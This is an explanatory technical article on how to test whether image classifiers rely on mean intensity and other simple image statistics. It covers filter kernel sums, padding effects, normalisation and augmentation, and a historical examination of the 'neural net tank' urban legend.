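# How to Tell Whether an Image Classifier Relies on Average Brightness and Other Simple Image Statistics

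## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on mean intensity?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from a collection of labelled images. Training can produce any rule that gets those labels right. If the dog photographs in the collection happen to be brighter than the cat photographs, a rule that measures brightness will get many labels right without detecting either animal.

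The simplest measure of an image's brightness is its mean intensity, the average of all its pixel values. People have long worried that classifiers rely on brightness, partly because of a story about a network that learned the brightness of photographs instead of the tanks in them. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the story is untrue as usually told. Experiments can test whether a particular network depends on brightness, but "depends" is ambiguous. Brightness can predict a label without affecting the network's output, or affect the output without changing the network's accuracy.

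### Splitting an image into its mean and the rest

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image consists of three such grids, for red, green and blue, and so has three mean intensities. Write the N values of a greyscale image as one long list x. Its mean intensity is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

Subtracting m from every pixel leaves a remainder r whose values sum to zero, so that

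x = m·1 + r,

where **1** stands for a list of N ones. The part m·1 is a flat grey image. The part r holds every difference between pixels, and with them every edge, outline and texture.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, use this split to compare two versions of a picture. They point out that removing the mean projects the image onto the hyperplane of images whose values sum to zero. The two parts are therefore independent, so adding 20 to every pixel raises m by 20 and leaves r unchanged, provided no pixel exceeds 255. Wang and colleagues then divide r by the standard deviation of the pixel values, their estimate of contrast, and call the result "structure". They separate it out because the lighting of a scene affects luminance and contrast but not the shapes of the objects.

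### What a convolutional network computes

Most experiments on this subject use convolutional networks. In *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) trained one small enough to trace from input to output. It takes a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels.

The first operation applies a filter, a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies the nine pixel values by the nine weights and adds up the products. It slides the filter across the image, repeating this calculation at each position. A filter with positive weights on the left and matching negative weights on the right gives large values at vertical edges and zero on flat areas. A filter whose nine weights are all 1/9 gives the local average brightness. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's small network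 has four layers of filters, with 2, 2, 6 and 6 channels, and each filter after the first layer combines all the channels of the previous layer.

The ReLU follows each convolution and replaces every negative value with zero. Without a step like this, the stack of layers would compute just a single weighted sum of the pixels.

Many networks also contain pooling layers, which reduce several neighbouring values, or a whole channel, to one number by taking the maximum or the average. *A novel statistical approach to analyze image classification* (2022) analyses a minimal design with one convolution followed by global max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the channel. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy instead shrink the grids by moving the filter four pixels at a time in two of the four layers.

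The last layer is fully connected, so each output is a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer. These outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest logit.

Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy used 250,000 generated images for training. On images not used in training, the small network labelled 91.7 per cent correctly, against a base rate of 35.3 per cent. The correct label depends on the intensity, or grey level, of a disc in the image. This differs from the image's mean intensity because the disc varies in size and dozens of small squares of random brightness lie around and over it.

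### What each statistic keeps

Mean intensity is one of many global image statistics, which are numbers computed over a whole image without regard to where things are. It keeps very little information about the image. For example, an image of four pixels that all have the value 100 has the same mean as one with the values 150, 70, 90 and 90, even though no pixel in the second image has the value 100.

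| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Mean | Variance | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | four pixels at 100 |
| Uneven | 150, 70 | 90, 90 | 100 | 900 | one at 70, two at 90, one at 150 |
| Chequered | 70, 130 | 130, 70 | 100 | 900 | two at 70, two at 130 |
| Striped | 70, 70 | 130, 130 | 100 | 900 | two at 70, two at 130 |

The variance, which is the average squared distance of the pixels from the mean, distinguishes the flat image from the others but does not distinguish the others from each other. The histogram, which counts how many pixels take each value, also distinguishes the uneven image from the chequered one. It cannot distinguish the chequered image from the striped one, because they contain the same pixels in a different arrangement, called a pixel permutation.

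Covariance, which measures how the values at two positions vary together, distinguishes the striped image from the chequered one. Horizontal neighbours in the striped image lie on the same side of the mean, so the product of their deviations is +900. In the chequered image they lie on opposite sides, and the product is −900. But turning the striped image upside down leaves the product for every pair of neighbours unchanged, so distinguishing it from the original requires the full arrangement of the pixels.

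The ranking is slightly approximate because researchers usually compute covariances over a set of images, and a set's covariances do not fix the histogram of any image in it. Covariances can still preserve much of a class's appearance. Belrose, Pope and colleagues generated images that matched a class in its means and covariances at every position and were otherwise as random as possible (*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, 2024). Handwritten digits made this way were clearly legible, and house numbers were less so. Fake photographs of animals and vehicles looked nothing like their classes.

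One can also train a classifier on each level and compare the results. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* (2019) did this for images of mirrored and glass objects. One classifier received only eight numbers per image: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of intensity and of colour saturation. Skewness describes how lopsided a histogram is, and kurtosis describes how heavy its tails are. Another classifier started from 3,381 texture statistics, and a convolutional network received the pixels themselves. The accuracy of the eight-number classifier shows how well these simple statistics predict the label, but not whether the convolutional network uses them.

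### Two different things called "the mean"

Papers on this subject use "the mean" for two quantities. Mean intensity, which engineers also call the DC component, is a single number computed from one image. The class mean image is a picture in which each pixel is the average value at that position over all the training images of one class. Pak (2016), in *Natural image statistics*, lecture slides on image compression, calls mean intensity the "simplest image statistic" and warns against confusing it with the mean over the sample. Belrose and colleagues use "first-order" statistics to mean averages at each position, not the brightness of an image as a whole.

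Mean intensity can fail to separate two classes whose class mean images differ, and it can separate two classes whose class mean images are identical. Suppose every image in one class has a top half of value 200 and a bottom half of value 0, and every image in the other class is the reverse. The class mean images are opposites, but every image has a mean intensity of 100, so mean intensity can't separate the classes. Now suppose one class contains only flat images of value 100, while the other contains equal numbers of flat images of value 50 and value 150. Both class mean images are flat grey at 100, but an image's mean intensity always identifies its class. Evidence that a network responds to class mean images is therefore not evidence that it measures average brightness.

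### Predictive, sensitivity and reliance

If the rule "dog if m is above 120" correctly labels 70 per cent of a collection of photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, then mean intensity is predictive in that collection, whether or not any network uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines predictivity similarly, as the probability that a threshold on a feature yields the correct label. A single threshold is not always enough, as the flat images at 50, 100 and 150 show, so the more general measure is the accuracy of the best possible rule that uses only m.

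Suppose also that some quantity g, computed only from the remainder r, is above 3 for every dog and below −3 for every cat. A network that uses g(r) as its score and outputs "dog" when the score is positive classifies every image correctly. A uniform shift does not change r, so it does not change the score. The network therefore does not use mean intensity, even though mean intensity predicts the label.

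Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when the statistic changes. For mean intensity, it is the difference between the output for x + c·1 and the output for x. A network with the score g(r) + 0.01·m is sensitive because brightening a photograph by 50 raises the score by 0.5. But m never exceeds 255, so the brightness term adds at most 2.55, which is not enough to lift any cat above zero. The network therefore classifies every photograph correctly at any brightness, and its accuracy does not depend on mean intensity even though its output does. This could change with a harder collection in which some cats have g(r) = −1, because reliance depends on the set of images as well as the network.

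A network relies on mean intensity to the extent that its accuracy depends on the statistic being present and informative. For example, a less capable network might use r poorly, give brightness a large weight, and get 85 per cent of the labels right. Suppose we then swap the means between randomly chosen photographs, so that photograph a becomes m_b·1 + r_a, which combines the mean of photograph b with a's own remainder. The collection contains the same means as before, but they are no longer related to the labels. If accuracy falls to 75 per cent, the network relied on mean intensity for ten percentage points of its accuracy.

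*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses this kind of exchange to define "model reliance" as the loss after switching divided by the ordinary loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance. If the loss is the error rate, the invented network has a model reliance of 25/15, or about 1.7. With a loss that depends on the size of the scores, however, even the network with the harmless 0.01·m term would have a value slightly different from 1. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) notes that permutation measures need only inputs and outputs, which makes the method easy to apply to a network whose workings are unknown.

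Other authors use "reliance" somewhat differently. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress a cue and report the share of the original accuracy that remains (75/85, or 88 per cent, in the example). They distinguish this from preference, which is about which cue decides the answer when two cues in an image conflict. Hermann and colleagues use "reliance" to mean how closely a network's decisions follow one feature rather than another, whether or not the decisions are correct, so their figures can't be converted into accuracy lost.

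A trained network can rely on one feature even when another predicts the label better. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes a five-layer network trained on artificial data with two features, an easy one that gave the right label 80 per cent of the time and a harder one that gave it 90 per cent of the time. The network relied on the easy one. The easy feature could also be read out of the network fairly accurately when it did not predict the label at all, so finding a quantity inside a network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

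Hermann and colleagues found something similar in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, tended to rely on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Mean intensity is computed from every pixel, which is some reason to expect networks to learn it easily, though neither experiment tested this.

### Why a held-out test is not enough

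A held-out test set drawn from the same collection as the training images contains the same accidental link between brightness and label, so relying on that link does not lower a network's accuracy on the test. Detecting this reliance requires images in which the link is broken.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the point with pictures of stars and moons. A classifier could solve both the training set and the matching test set by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, which is lower for the moons because they are smaller. On a black background, counting white pixels is the same as measuring mean intensity. Counting would fail on test images in which the sizes of the stars and moons were randomised. The fully connected network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned to use location, and its performance fell to chance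 when they removed the link between location and class.

Geirhos and colleagues call a feature of this kind a shortcut if it helps on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. There is no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, and whether mean intensity counts as a shortcut can depend on the definition used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. If r is the core part and m the spurious part, m is not a shortcut by this definition in the dog and cat collection, because r determines every label and m adds no information. This holds even for the less capable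 network that lost ten points without m. By the looser definition of Geirhos and colleagues, the same network has taken a shortcut if it is applied to photographs in which dogs are no brighter than cats.

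## Did a network ever learn brightness instead of tanks?

In the usual version of the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of woods with tanks in them and 100 of woods without, and trained a network on half of each set. The network labelled all of the remaining 100 photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

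Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told the story this way in a 2008 essay now on the website Read the Sequences. Fraser (1998) told nearly the same story ten years earlier, including the 200 photographs and the Pentagon's suspicion. The held-out photographs had the same link between weather and label as the training photographs, so the mistake showed up only on the Pentagon's new ones. Both writers warned that the story might not be true.

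### How the versions disagree

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects about twenty versions of the tank story. The best-known early one is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, and his brother Stuart. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told another in a January 2011 interview with Web of Stories, *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network.

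| | Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) | Yudkowsky (2008) | Minsky (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the project | The army | Researchers working for the US Army | An American research institution |
| Tanks | Sticking out from behind trees | Camouflaged | Camouflaged |
| Number of photographs | Not given | 200 | Not given |
| Photographs taken in sunshine | Those with tanks | Those without tanks | Weather plays no part |
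| Source of the difference | Weather | Weather | Development of two rolls of film |
| What the network learned | Shadows or no shadows | Cloudy or sunny | Total amount of light |
| How the mistake came out | The researchers took more photographs | The Pentagon ran its own tests | The researchers found out within hours |

The sun even changes sides, shining on the tanks in 1992 and on the empty woods in 2008.

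Versions of the story also differ in which cue the network supposedly learned. Minsky's "total amount of light" is mean intensity multiplied by the number of pixels, so the two measures are equivalent for photographs of equal size. Shadows darken some parts of a scene and leave others bright, so they change the variance and the pattern of edges as well as the mean. A photographer could adjust the exposure until photographs of a wood with shadows and a wood without them had the same mean intensity, and a network that had learned shadows could still tell them apart. Fernando Pereira's 1994 version does concern the mean, since the tank images had a very different "average intensity" from the others. He told it to ask whether anyone knew if it had really happened.

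Branwen lists many more contradictions. Storytellers have set the events in the 1960s, in the 1980s and during the Gulf War of 1991. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and they stand in forests, fields, deserts or swamps. In one version the network used the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had visited the range in the morning, when the tanks were there, and again after lunch, when it was empty. One man remembered that when he heard the story in 1984, it was about pigeons.

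The lack of a source is stronger evidence against the story than the contradictions, since people also garble true stories. According to Branwen, when a version has a reference at all, it leads to another recent retelling, often the one by Dreyfus, and can be traced no further. The Dreyfus brothers cited nothing and called the story a "legend" in their article. Jeff Kaufman, who searched for the origin in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book published the same year as the article, but without calling the story a legend.

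Just before telling the tank story in his interview, Minsky describes a friend in Italy whose perceptron could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart, and the friend confirmed it. Minsky witnessed this discovery himself, but he does not claim to have been involved in the tank story and gives no person, institution or date for it.

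Kaufman also found it suspicious that nobody from such a project had come forward to correct the story. He argued that the events could only have happened five to ten years before the 1992 article, which left little time for them to become a legend. He withdrew that argument in 2017, after a reader pointed him to tank-recognition research from 1964.

### Where the story probably came from

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who was not part of the project, emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. The email appears in the online discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny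 day and the picture without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin was recalling a suggestion from fifty years earlier, and he did not claim that anyone had confirmed it. Branwen argues that Fredkin, who was well connected in a small field, would probably have heard of any confirmation and mentioned it.

Branwen's candidate for the talk is work by two researchers at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania. Their paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964), describes a two-level system for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal later explained that the first level consisted of threshold units, each of which computed a weighted sum over a small patch of the image and output yes or no depending on whether the sum passed a threshold. The patches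 overlapped, and further threshold units combined the outputs into a decision. Kanal and his colleagues estimated the weights with statistical methods instead of adjusting them repeatedly during training.

In 1991, Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough on tanks for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports. He said the agency then gave the promised funding to a group working on optical methods. Branwen found that neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure or the later field test that is central to most versions of the story.

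Branwen suggests that Fredkin's question gradually became a legend. The speaker could not answer it on the spot, and people in the audience repeated it as a clever criticism. As the story spread, people began to describe the possible flaw as an actual one, and different tellers added different endings to explain how the researchers had found it. Secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing the results that might have corrected the story, and Dreyfus eventually put one version into print.

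This is plausible, but no document connects Fredkin's remark to Kanal and Randall. Fredkin did not name the speaker. His "random net" is an odd description of a system with statistically designed weights, and he remembered two pictures of a field rather than a collection of aerial photographs. Other groups were working on similar problems. Murray (1961), for example, reported perceptron experiments on tasks typical of aerial photo interpretation, with support from the US Office of Naval Research.

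Branwen replies that if some other military project were the real source, its reports or spin-offs should have surfaced by now. That argument has since become weaker, because declassified documents have revealed that the US National Photographic Interpretation Center worked secretly from 1963 to 1966 on turning a perceptron into a tool for its analysts. A project could evidently stay secret for decades, but the existence of this one is not evidence that its network learned brightness.

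### Why the Laplacian matters

If Fredkin did hear a talk about Kanal and Randall's system, there is a further reason to doubt his explanation. The researchers processed their photographs with a Laplacian, a filter that measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. A common version adds the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

L = x_up + x_down + x_left + x_right − 4·x_centre.

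The filter's weights are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, so their total, the kernel sum, is zero. The output is therefore zero on any flat area, dark or bright. If a vertical edge has pixels of value 100 on its left and 160 on its right, a pixel just left of the edge has three neighbours of value 100 and one of 160, so L = 460 − 400 = 60. Brightening the whole picture uniformly doesn't change the output. Adding 50 to every pixel, for example, gives 660 − 600, which is still 60.

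Kanal and Randall also binarised their images, so the classifier received only black and white pixels instead of the original grey levels. In a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, Kanal and four colleagues wrote that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale". They wanted this because brightness was of little use for finding targets. Branwen doubts that their system could have learned overall brightness. He adds that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar lighting conditions and from too low an altitude for clouds to appear.

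The argument is strong against Minsky's version and weaker against the others. Besides adding a constant to every pixel, sunshine increases contrast and casts shadows, which have edges. Suppose a cloudy day halves every pixel value, so that the two sides of the edge become 50 and 80. The Laplacian then gives 30 instead of 60. If the researchers had turned every result above 40 white and the rest black, the edge would have appeared in the sunny picture but not in the cloudy one. A classifier could then have used the number of white pixels to tell the weather. Whether this could have happened depends on how Kanal and Randall chose their threshold, and Branwen found their description of that step hard to follow.

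Branwen concludes that the tank story is an urban legend, "definitely not real as usually told", and the evidence supports this. Nobody has produced a network, a set of photographs or a report of the failed test, and the earliest account from anyone who claims to have been present is about a question after a talk. Some early network may still have learned to detect bright photographs without anyone writing it down. The story now has an official-looking entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, where *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is filed under Incident 293, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

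### Would a modern network make this mistake?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias, the danger described in the false tank story, is real. Researchers can accidentally collect images in a way that gives away the label. He relays a confirmed case that closely resembles the story. Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The team's classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which shows which pixels influence the output, revealed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

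Branwen disputes that such bias often makes a system useless. If it did, he argues, people would have many real examples of failed systems and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction. He cites a 2011 comparison of image collections in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros found that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, usually performed worse on collections they had not been trained on. One car detector dropped from 57 to 36 per cent. Branwen stresses that none of the classifiers fell close to zero, so they had all learned something that also worked on other collections.

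That is a fair reading, though a drop of 21 percentage points would matter a lot to anyone using the detector. We also can't tell from the comparison which cues caused the drop. The shortage of famous failures is hard to interpret too, because researchers who catch a mistake like Dietterich's before releasing a system have little reason to publicise it.

Branwen also objects that the story makes failures seem obvious and funny. He worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal very competently, since better data would not correct them. For teaching, he would replace the tank story with documented cases, but these can turn into legends too. Many people have heard of a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, as if this had surprised its makers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice.

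On the narrower question of brightness, Branwen's view, written around 2017, was that a convolutional network could in principle make the mistake but was much less likely to than a network of the 1960s. He gave six reasons:

1. Engineers commonly normalise images before training, and rescaling the pixel values tends to remove differences in overall brightness.
2. They also augment the data with altered copies of each image, including brighter and darker ones, which makes brightness a less dependable cue.
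3. Convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards edges and other local structure over global averages.
4. Training usually begins on a large and varied collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and no cheap trick works across so many classes.
5. Visualisations would give warning, because the filters of a brightness detector would look like noise and a heatmap of influential pixels would not settle on the tank.
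6. A network that measured only brightness would fail at localisation, the task of marking where in the picture the tank is.

Branwen offered these points as a guess and did not run experiments on them, though each can be tested. They assume that engineers start from a pretrained network, augment their data and inspect the result, so they are less reassuring about a small network trained from scratch on 100 photographs, as in the story.

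Branwen was also asking about a network that uses only average brightness. A network can instead rely partly on brightness and partly on shapes. Such a network could have ordinary edge detectors, produce heatmaps that highlight the tank, and locate the tank correctly in most pictures, but still lose accuracy if the weather changed. Visualisation and localisation are much less likely to expose this partial reliance than the complete failure in the story. The case that modern networks avoid the problem therefore depends more heavily on whether normalisation, augmentation and a preference for edges stop them from using average brightness.

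## Can a convolutional network measure mean intensity, and what prevents it?

A convolutional network can compute an image's mean intensity with one filter and one pooling layer. Whether a trained network does something similar depends largely on the kernel sum of each of its first filters, which is the total of the filter's weights.

Suppose a filter has weights w₁ to w_k and lies over a patch with pixel values x₁ to x_k. Its response is

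y = w₁x₁ + … + w_k·x_k + b,

where b is a constant, called the bias, that the network also learns. If we add d to every pixel, the response becomes

y + d·S, with S = w₁ + … + w_k.

An averaging filter with nine weights of 1/9 has a kernel sum S of 1, so adding 20 to every pixel raises its response by 20. An edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 has a kernel sum of 0, so its response stays the same. The same is true of the Laplacian that Kanal and Randall used. But a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1.2 has a kernel sum of 0.2, so its response rises by 4, even though it would look much like an ordinary edge detector when plotted.

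Some networks are meant to preserve the overall level of their input. *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* (2022) states that a weighted sum preserves a uniform offset if and only if its weights add up to 1. A filter meant to ignore brightness needs weights that add up to 0 instead.

A network can estimate the mean intensity by applying the averaging filter and then averaging its responses over all positions, a step called global average pooling. The result is slightly off because pixels at the border fall into fewer patches. A single-pixel filter with weight 1 gives the exact mean. The ReLU leaves the responses unchanged because pixel values are never negative. If preprocessing subtracts a constant from the pixels, a large enough bias keeps the responses positive.

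Averaging an edge filter's responses without a ReLU gives a value near zero, because nearly every pixel is counted once with weight −1 and once with weight 1. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) analyse a network with one layer of filters, no ReLU and global average pooling. Its output depends only on the average filter and the average patch. In a greyscale image, every pixel of the average patch is close to the mean intensity, so the network can measure little else. Adding a ReLU before the averaging lets the network measure more, because it stops falling edges from cancelling rising ones.

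If every filter in the first layer has a kernel sum of zero, a uniform shift in intensity leaves the layer's output unchanged away from the border, and later layers cannot recover the shift from that output. But a network with averaging filters in its first layer can still be insensitive to brightness, because a later layer can subtract one averaging channel from another.

### How brightness gets in at the border

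Networks usually surround an image with zeros, called zero padding, so that a filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. This padding lets edge filters respond to uniform brightness. In a 224 by 224 image whose pixels all have the value 100, a horizontal filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives −100 + 100 = 0 in the interior. The response is 100 in the leftmost column, where the pixel on the left is padding, and −100 in the rightmost column, where the pixel on the right is padding.

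The filter therefore responds at 448 of the 50,176 positions, or 0.9 per cent. The responses in the two columns cancel in a plain average. If a ReLU comes first, only the left column's responses remain, and the average is 100/224, or about 0.45. This average is small but proportional to the image's brightness, and a later layer can multiply it by any weight. The Laplacian responds at all 892 border positions, with −100 along the sides and −200 in the corners. These responses do not cancel, and they average about −1.8 over the image.

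In an ordinary photograph, both filters measure the brightness of pixels near the border instead of the mean of the whole image. Each later layer of 3-by-3 filters extends the affected region one position further inward, while the grids shrink. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the final grid is 7 by 7, and 24 of its 49 positions lie on the border. Engineers can prevent this border effect by padding with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, which keeps a flat image flat.

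### What averaging can and cannot compute

Many networks end with global average pooling and one fully connected layer, so each logit is a weighted sum of averaged local responses. If every response depends on only a small part of the image, such a network can distinguish images with a high mean intensity from those with a low one, but not images with a medium mean from those with a very low or very high one.

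An example uses four images, each divided into three vertical bands, and a network in which each response depends on less than a third of the image's width.

| Left band | Middle band | Right band | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| 240 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 0 | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| 240 | 120 | 240 | 200 |

No single response depends on both outer bands, so turning the left band white changes the logit by the same amount, p, whether the right band is black or white. Turning the right band white changes it by q. If the image with both outer bands black has logit s, the other three have logits s + p, s + q and s + p + q. The logits of the two medium images add up to 2s + p + q, and so do those of the two extreme images, so no threshold can have both medium logits above it and both extreme logits below it. A threshold can separate the darkest image from the brightest if p and q are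 positive.

The same argument applies to any two regions too far apart for a single response to depend on both. If the logit depends on the image only through its mean, it must change linearly with the mean. This remains true if the average is replaced with a fully connected layer that weights positions differently, because the logit is still a sum of local terms.

Flat images can hide this limit by making a network appear to measure whether the mean is medium. Two single-pixel filters with ReLUs can compute each pixel's distance from 100, and the average of that distance separates flat images of value 100 from flat images of value 50 or 150. A chequerboard of 50 and 150 also has a mean of 100, but the network would group it with the flat images of 50 and 150.

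A nonlinear layer after the pooling can remove the limit. If the mean is m, one ReLU unit can compute max(0, m − 100) and another max(0, 100 − m), and their sum is the distance of the mean from 100. The limit also doesn't apply if the responses before pooling depend on the whole image. In ResNet-50, the filters in the last layers can depend on all of a 224-by-224 image. The limit therefore matters mainly for shallow networks, including many of the small ones that researchers build for controlled experiments.

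### Why trained filters respond weakly to brightness

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives the bias of convolutional networks towards edges as one reason to doubt that a modern network would learn brightness. Chowers and Weiss measured this bias in the first layer. They divided small image patches into components, ranging from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, and calculated how strongly a network's filters responded to each. The random filters responded about equally to all components before training, but after training the response peaked at medium detail and was weak for both very gradual changes and very fine detail.

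The result hardly varied between networks. The profiles had a correlation of 0.99 between copies of VGG11, an 11-layer network, trained from different random starts on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The correlation between VGG11 and ResNet-18 was 0.87.

Chowers and Weiss found evidence against the obvious explanation for such filters, that they help a network recognise objects under different lighting. When they gave the training images random labels, which had no relation to the objects shown, the profiles still had a correlation of 0.90 with those from the correct labels. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deep networks performed almost as well as when that layer was trained.

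They attribute the profile to the statistics of image patches and to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. In their simplified network without ReLUs, the filters' response to a component after t steps is roughly proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ,

where λ is the typical size of the component in the training patches and η is the size of a training step. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so patches differ much more in overall brightness than in fine detail, and brightness has a large λ. The table shows the formula for three invented components, with η = 0.1.

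| Component | λ | After 1 step | After 20 steps | After very many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat brightness | 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Medium detail | 1 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Fine detail | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

The filters pick up brightness first, but their weights on medium detail then overtake their weights on brightness. After 20 steps, multiplying the brightness weight by the size of the brightness component still gives a response of 0.33 × 3, or about 1, compared with 0.88 for medium detail. The small weights only offset the large variation in brightness, and the second layer still receives plenty of information about it. Measurements on real networks also suggest a partial effect. The correlation between pixels ten positions apart was above 0.5 in the original colour values and around 0.2 in the output of a trained first layer.

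The formula also assumes that no single component is correlated with the label. Chowers and Weiss found correlations close to zero in CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, but the assumption is false in a collection where brightness predicts the label. Chowers and Weiss tested a similar case by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by the strength of one component and using the rank as the label. The learned filters then no longer resembled those from random labels. Edge-detector-like filters learned from ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence about a network trained from scratch on 100 bright pictures and 100 dark ones.

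### Does normalisation remove brightness?

"Normalisation" covers several operations, and most of them leave differences in brightness between images intact. The most common one subtracts the dataset's mean from every pixel and divides by its standard deviation. If the dog photographs have a mean intensity of 130 and the cat photographs 110, subtracting 120 gives 10 and −10. Dividing by 50 gives 0.2 and −0.2, and a threshold at zero still separates them. Whitening, which also rescales the components of the images to equal size, shrinks these differences but does not erase them, so a network can enlarge them again.

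Per-image standardisation erases mean brightness and contrast by subtracting each image's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, use it for image denoising, where a change in the input's brightness or contrast should change the output in the same way. They standardise the image, run any network on it, and then restore the original mean and contrast. They prove that every function that responds to brightness and contrast changes in this way can be written as these three steps. On a graphics processor, the extra steps added no measurable time, while an earlier method that constrained every layer was up to 1.6 times slower.

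A classifier can leave out the restoring step. Its output then cannot depend on mean intensity, even through the padding, because the network never receives the mean. Saied and Fleuret compute one mean over all three colour channels, which removes overall brightness but leaves any colour cast, such as a reddish tint. Computing a separate mean for each channel would remove the cast too. Both versions leave other features that correlate with brightness, such as shadows, noise in dim photographs, and patches of sky that have lost their detail because the pixels reached 255.

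Batch normalisation keeps differences in brightness between images, so it doesn't prevent a network from measuring mean intensity. During training, the layer subtracts each channel's average over the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation over the batch, so a bright image remains brighter than a dark one in the same batch. At test time it uses stored averages from training, so it only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, which rescales a uniform shift but doesn't remove it.

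Instance normalisation subtracts each channel's average within a single image and divides by its standard deviation. A uniform shift in the input adds the same amount, d·S, to every position in a convolution's output away from the border, so subtracting the channel's average removes it. Permuted adaptive instance normalisation, a training method, swaps these averages and standard deviations between images.

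Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, cut the image into square patches and use a set of large filters to turn each patch into a list of numbers, so the kernel-sum rule applies to this step too. Layer normalisation, which these networks usually contain, then subtracts each list's average. A uniform shift in brightness changes each number by an amount that depends on its filter's kernel sum, so the subtraction removes only the part of the change that all the numbers share. No patch extends past the edge of the image, so the border exception does not arise. Transformers also let every patch exchange information with every other, so the limit on pooled local responses does not apply.

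### What brightness augmentation covers

Augmentation with brighter and darker copies weakens the brightness cue more when the range of changes is wider. Suppose every cat photograph has a mean intensity of 110 and every dog photograph a mean of 130. If we shift each image by a random amount of up to 10 in either direction, the cat means fall between 100 and 120 and the dog means between 120 and 140, so a threshold at 120 still separates the classes perfectly. With shifts of up to 40, the ranges are 70 to 150 and 90 to 170, and the best threshold classifies 62.5 per cent of images correctly. With shifts of up to 100, that falls to 55 per cent.

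Wide augmentation therefore makes brightness a poor cue but not a useless one, and a network can still use it when the shapes in an image are unclear. Training also doesn't guarantee how the network will behave at brightness levels outside the training range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on this second problem. Baseline classifiers were trained on medium-brightness photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of all brightness levels. Three other training methods used a model that had learned to turn medium-brightness images into images of any brightness. Two of them beat the baselines by as much as 10 per cent, while the third was about 10 per cent worse. Covering the full range can help, but the result evidently depends on how the training uses it.

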